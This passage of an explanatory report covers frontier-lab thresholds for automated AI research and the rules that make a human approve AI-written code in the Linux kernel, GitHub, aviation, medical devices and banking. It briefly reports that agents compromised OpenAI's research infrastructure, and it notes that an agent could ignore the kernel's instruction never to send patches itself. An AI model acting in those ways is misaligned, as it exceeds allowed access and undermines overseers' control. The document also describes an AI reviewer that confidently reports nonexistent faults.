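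Whether Anthropic has crossed this line is in dispute. In February it argued in a report that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too broad. In August Anthropic still believed it was below the line, but was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. In November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

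Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, thinks the results show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, but it covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. Whether Anthropic has crossed it therefore depends on whether benchmark scores are a fair measure of overall progress. The threshold is also difficult for anyone outside the company to enforce, because assessing it requires 11 weeks of privileged access.

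The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches "High" if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024, and OpenAI must then protect it with stronger security. A model reaches "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research or produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In a recent internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a 2024 model combined with a mid-career engineer's help, so most of them would presumably say it has reached "High".

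Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also separates acceleration from automation. One threshold applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when a model can, at a comparable cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI. At both thresholds, the framework calls for stronger protection against model theft.

OpenAI has stopped some of its own research for safety reasons, though not because of a threshold for automated research. On 20 July 2026, it shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class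 models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

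## Linux, regulated industries and employers: rules that require a person

The frontier laboratories' policies call for stronger precautions once AI can do a certain amount of research, but other organisations reserve some jobs for people no matter how capable the agent is. They have at least four reasons: someone has to be legally responsible, faults should be found before release, maintainers have little time, and somebody may need to understand the system years later. A rule can serve one of these purposes well without serving the others.

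### A signature on every kernel patch

The Linux kernel runs on Android phones and most of the world's servers. Developers propose changes as patches, usually emailed to the maintainers of the relevant code. Each patch has a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The project introduced the certificate in 2004, when the company SCO was claiming in court that Linux contained its code.

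The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify the patch's origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the patch.

The code's origin is probably the hardest thing for that person to check, because a model can reproduce code from its training data and the contributor may have no practical way to recognise it. In 2025 LWN, a news site for Linux developers, described concern that accepting such code could expose the project to another lawsuit like SCO's. The signature identifies someone who vouched for the code, but it doesn't remove this risk.

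Agents may do much of the other work. Under the kernel's procedure, an agent that finds a bug should reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and state what it could not check. The agent then leaves the result with the person and "must never send anything itself". An agent could ignore this instruction, so a contributor who wants to be sure it sends nothing has to deny it access to email.

### The end of the AI label

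For most of 2026, kernel rules also required an "Assisted-by" line on patches written with AI help, which originally named the agent and the model. In July, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated a proposal to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming models gave their makers free advertising. Corbet said at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before applying patches.

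Few contributors used the label. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that it appeared on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, about 10 per cent. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors used language models. Although the first figure is a share of changes and the second a share of people, a reviewer could clearly conclude very little from a missing label.

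On the Linux kernel mailing list, one developer argued that nobody could prove an unlabelled patch came from AI, so the labelling rule penalised honest contributors. Another replied that people who hid their use of AI would lose the maintainers' trust. Laurent Pinchart wanted to keep some required form of disclosure, because a policy makes the project's expectations clear even if some people cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what enters it, cared only whether contributors understood their code. About 30 senior developers agreed in October to drop the label, and by early November it was no longer in the documentation.

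Contributors still have to disclose AI help in other ways. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells them to describe the tools they used, the parts affected, the prompts and the testing, except for trivial help such as spelling corrections. They must also be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, a maintainer may reject the work without a detailed review. Kubernetes similarly requires disclosure but forbids "assisted-by" lines in the permanent record, according to a message on the Linux kernel mailing list.

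### Protecting the people who review

An agent can produce a patch in minutes, but a maintainer may need an hour to find that it is wrong. Torvalds has advised giving low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor their tools, and has said it is time to make contributing harder for newcomers. Linux 7.3 had nearly 800 first-time contributors.

The kernel's bug procedure moves some of the work back to the submitter, who has to supply a tested fix with the report. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) describes further changes made in November. A report of a bug found with AI must include code that triggers the bug, and maintainers should seriously doubt the report if that code doesn't work. Several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day, so secrecy would protect nobody, and the project handles fixes for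 these bugs in public while keeping the exploit details private.

AI reviewers can waste maintainers' time too. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026) describes Sashiko, a program that reviews patches on many kernel mailing lists. It finds real bugs, but in difficult areas it also confidently reports faults based on hardware details that don't exist, and a maintainer then has to disprove them.

Some projects have stricter rules. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans For AI Tool* (2026) reports that the operating system NetBSD bans AI-generated code and that cURL, a tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty programme because of poor AI submissions. QGIS, a free mapping program, adopted a moratorium on AI-assisted contributions in 2026. A ban has the same weakness as the kernel's label, since maintainers can't reliably tell who has broken it. Hiding AI use can also do lasting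 damage. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reports that most contributors to GZDoom, a version of the engine behind the game Doom, left for a rival version after discovering undisclosed AI patches.

GitHub restricts who may approve an agent's work. When it launched its coding agent in May 2025, the agent could not approve or merge its own pull requests. If a repository required an approval, the person who had assigned the task couldn't supply it either. Otherwise one engineer could have used the agent to put code into the product without any colleague seeing it. This rule has no effect in repositories that don't require approvals. At Sentry, the employee who gave Junior its task also approved the result, and that approval would not have counted under GitHub's rule for its own agent.

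### Matching approval to possible harm

Regulators of safety-critical software required independent checks long before AI could write code. DO-178C, the standard that American and European aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Thirty of them require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. For software whose failure would be serious but not catastrophic (Level C), 5 of the 62 objectives require it.

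DO-178C allows a tool to replace the human checker if it does an equivalent job. The manufacturer generally has to qualify the tool by producing evidence that it works reliably for that purpose. This is much easier for a program that follows fixed rules than for a language model, whose answers can vary. In practice the standard therefore keeps people doing the checking, although its wording does not rule out a sufficiently reliable AI checker.

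American rules for medical devices tie approval more closely to an individual. Since February 2026 they have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a manufacturer to review, verify and approve a design change before implementing it. If the manufacturer uses electronic signatures under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, each signature must belong to one individual, and the record must state whether it means authorship, review or approval. An agent that approved a change through an engineer's account could not satisfy the signature rules.

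*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a general method for deciding how much human approval AI-written code needs. The method uses four ratings: whether the code affects a function that regulators treat as strategic, how directly it affects customers, whether the company can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data are. Together, the ratings place the code in one of three tiers.

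| Tier | Example | What a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for approving loans | The approach before the agent writes any code, and later the release |
| 2 | Changing the transfer screen in a banking app | The release |
| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Nothing, unless monitoring finds a problem |

The billing repair would probably be in Tier 2, because it affects customers directly but does not decide who gets a loan. A person would have to approve its release but not the plan. If the agent had not accounted for customers with no country on file, the approver would have to notice the omission in finished code that had passed its tests.

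Kang's main regulatory source is the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, which requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for strategic functions such as approving credit, accounts or transfers. The policy covers AI that helps make those decisions, and Kang extends the principle to ordinary programs that an agent has written to make them. This extension is a sensible precaution, since a fault in such a program could affect thousands of loans, but no regulator has endorsed it.

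The proposal also puts its rules in an order that can reduce oversight when a risk rises, which Kang argues can never happen. An internal tool that connects directly to the loan approval program goes in Tier 1 because of that connection. If the tool also serves customers, an earlier rule puts it in Tier 2, which requires less oversight, and the procedure stops before checking for connections. The check for uncertain information also comes too late. Moving both checks to the start would fix this.

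Kang estimates that a company would keep about 91 per cent of the speed it gets from unsupervised agents. The estimate assumes that 70 per cent of tasks run at 98 per cent of full speed, 20 per cent at 85 and 10 per cent at 55. If those are shares of equally large tasks, the right calculation adds up the time they take:

speed kept = 1 / (0.70/0.98 + 0.20/0.85 + 0.10/0.55) = 0.88

The difference is small, and the assumed speeds matter more, because no company has yet used the system.

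### Amazon's disputed outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had linked some recent outages in its retail business to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon's shopping site had been down for nearly six hours that month.

Amazon disputed the connection with AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal document. Amazon had responded similarly to reports that its coding agent Kiro interrupted a cloud service in December 2025. It blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

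If Amazon's account is right, a senior engineer who reviewed only AI-written code would have prevented none of the retail outages. A rule that covered AI advice might have prevented one, but only if the engineer who used the advice had disclosed it and the reviewer had known that the document was out of date. Peer review for access to live systems doesn't depend on disclosure, because it applies to anyone who could cause an outage, with or without AI.

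### Who is liable when nobody read the code

Stanford Law School uses StrongDM's ban on human review to ask who would be liable for a fault that no person saw: the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. It points out that software contracts still contain the broad disclaimers that companies wrote for human-written code. A seller could instead promise a certain test score, but insurers have no established way to price that risk.

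A new EU directive on product liability, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injury, property damage and loss of personal data caused by defects. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, so the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that an agent wrote the code or that nobody reviewed it. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the British customer would have to recover the late fee under other law.

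Stanford Law School's deeper worry is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to repair it. The same can happen with code written by people. Linux Stans reports that Torvalds recently used AI tools to make sense of a bug report about kernel code too obscure for him to follow. A test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. So AI can restore some lost understanding, at least where someone can test its explanation.

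### Signing without reading

A common objection to all these rules is that a person can sign without reading, as the Sentry employee nearly did. Whether this defeats a rule depends on the rule's purpose.

| Purpose | What the person must do | Value of an unread signature |
|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | Accept it under their own name | Considerable, though the signer may have certified something false |
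| Quality | Find faults | Almost none |
| Saving maintainers' time | Test and filter work before submitting it | None, because the maintainers have to do it |
| Later understanding | Learn how the change works | None |

Kang suggests detecting careless approval by recording how long reviews take and how often reviewers change anything. These records are useful warnings, but a quick approval may be right for a simple change, and a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it.

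Another part of the proposal could reward careless review. A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive clean releases, provided that monitoring has found no anomalies, reviewers have rejected fewer than 5 per cent of changes and the compliance team agrees. A reviewer who approves everything meets the condition on rejections. The run of clean releases is also weak evidence, because a type of change that fails one time in ten has a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of producing 20 successes in a row.

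A company could test its reviewers by planting faults in some changes, on a copy of the code that can't reach customers, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Meta checked its tests the same way. If the billing company planted 50 faults and its engineers approved 40 of them, it would know that their signatures offered little protection.

A company could test whether an extra approval prevents outages by requiring it for a random half of similar changes and comparing the failure rates. If 2 per cent of changes normally caused a failure and the approval halved that rate, the company would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Amazon could run such a trial, but a small firm probably couldn't.

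The Linux project already has some of the necessary records, because contributors who fix a bug should name the earlier change that introduced it. Developers could never soundly compare how often AI-assisted and other patches later needed repair, because so few contributors labeled their AI-assisted patches, and the comparison is now even harder. They could still use the records to check whether patches that received a careful second review needed fewer repairs than similar patches that didn't.
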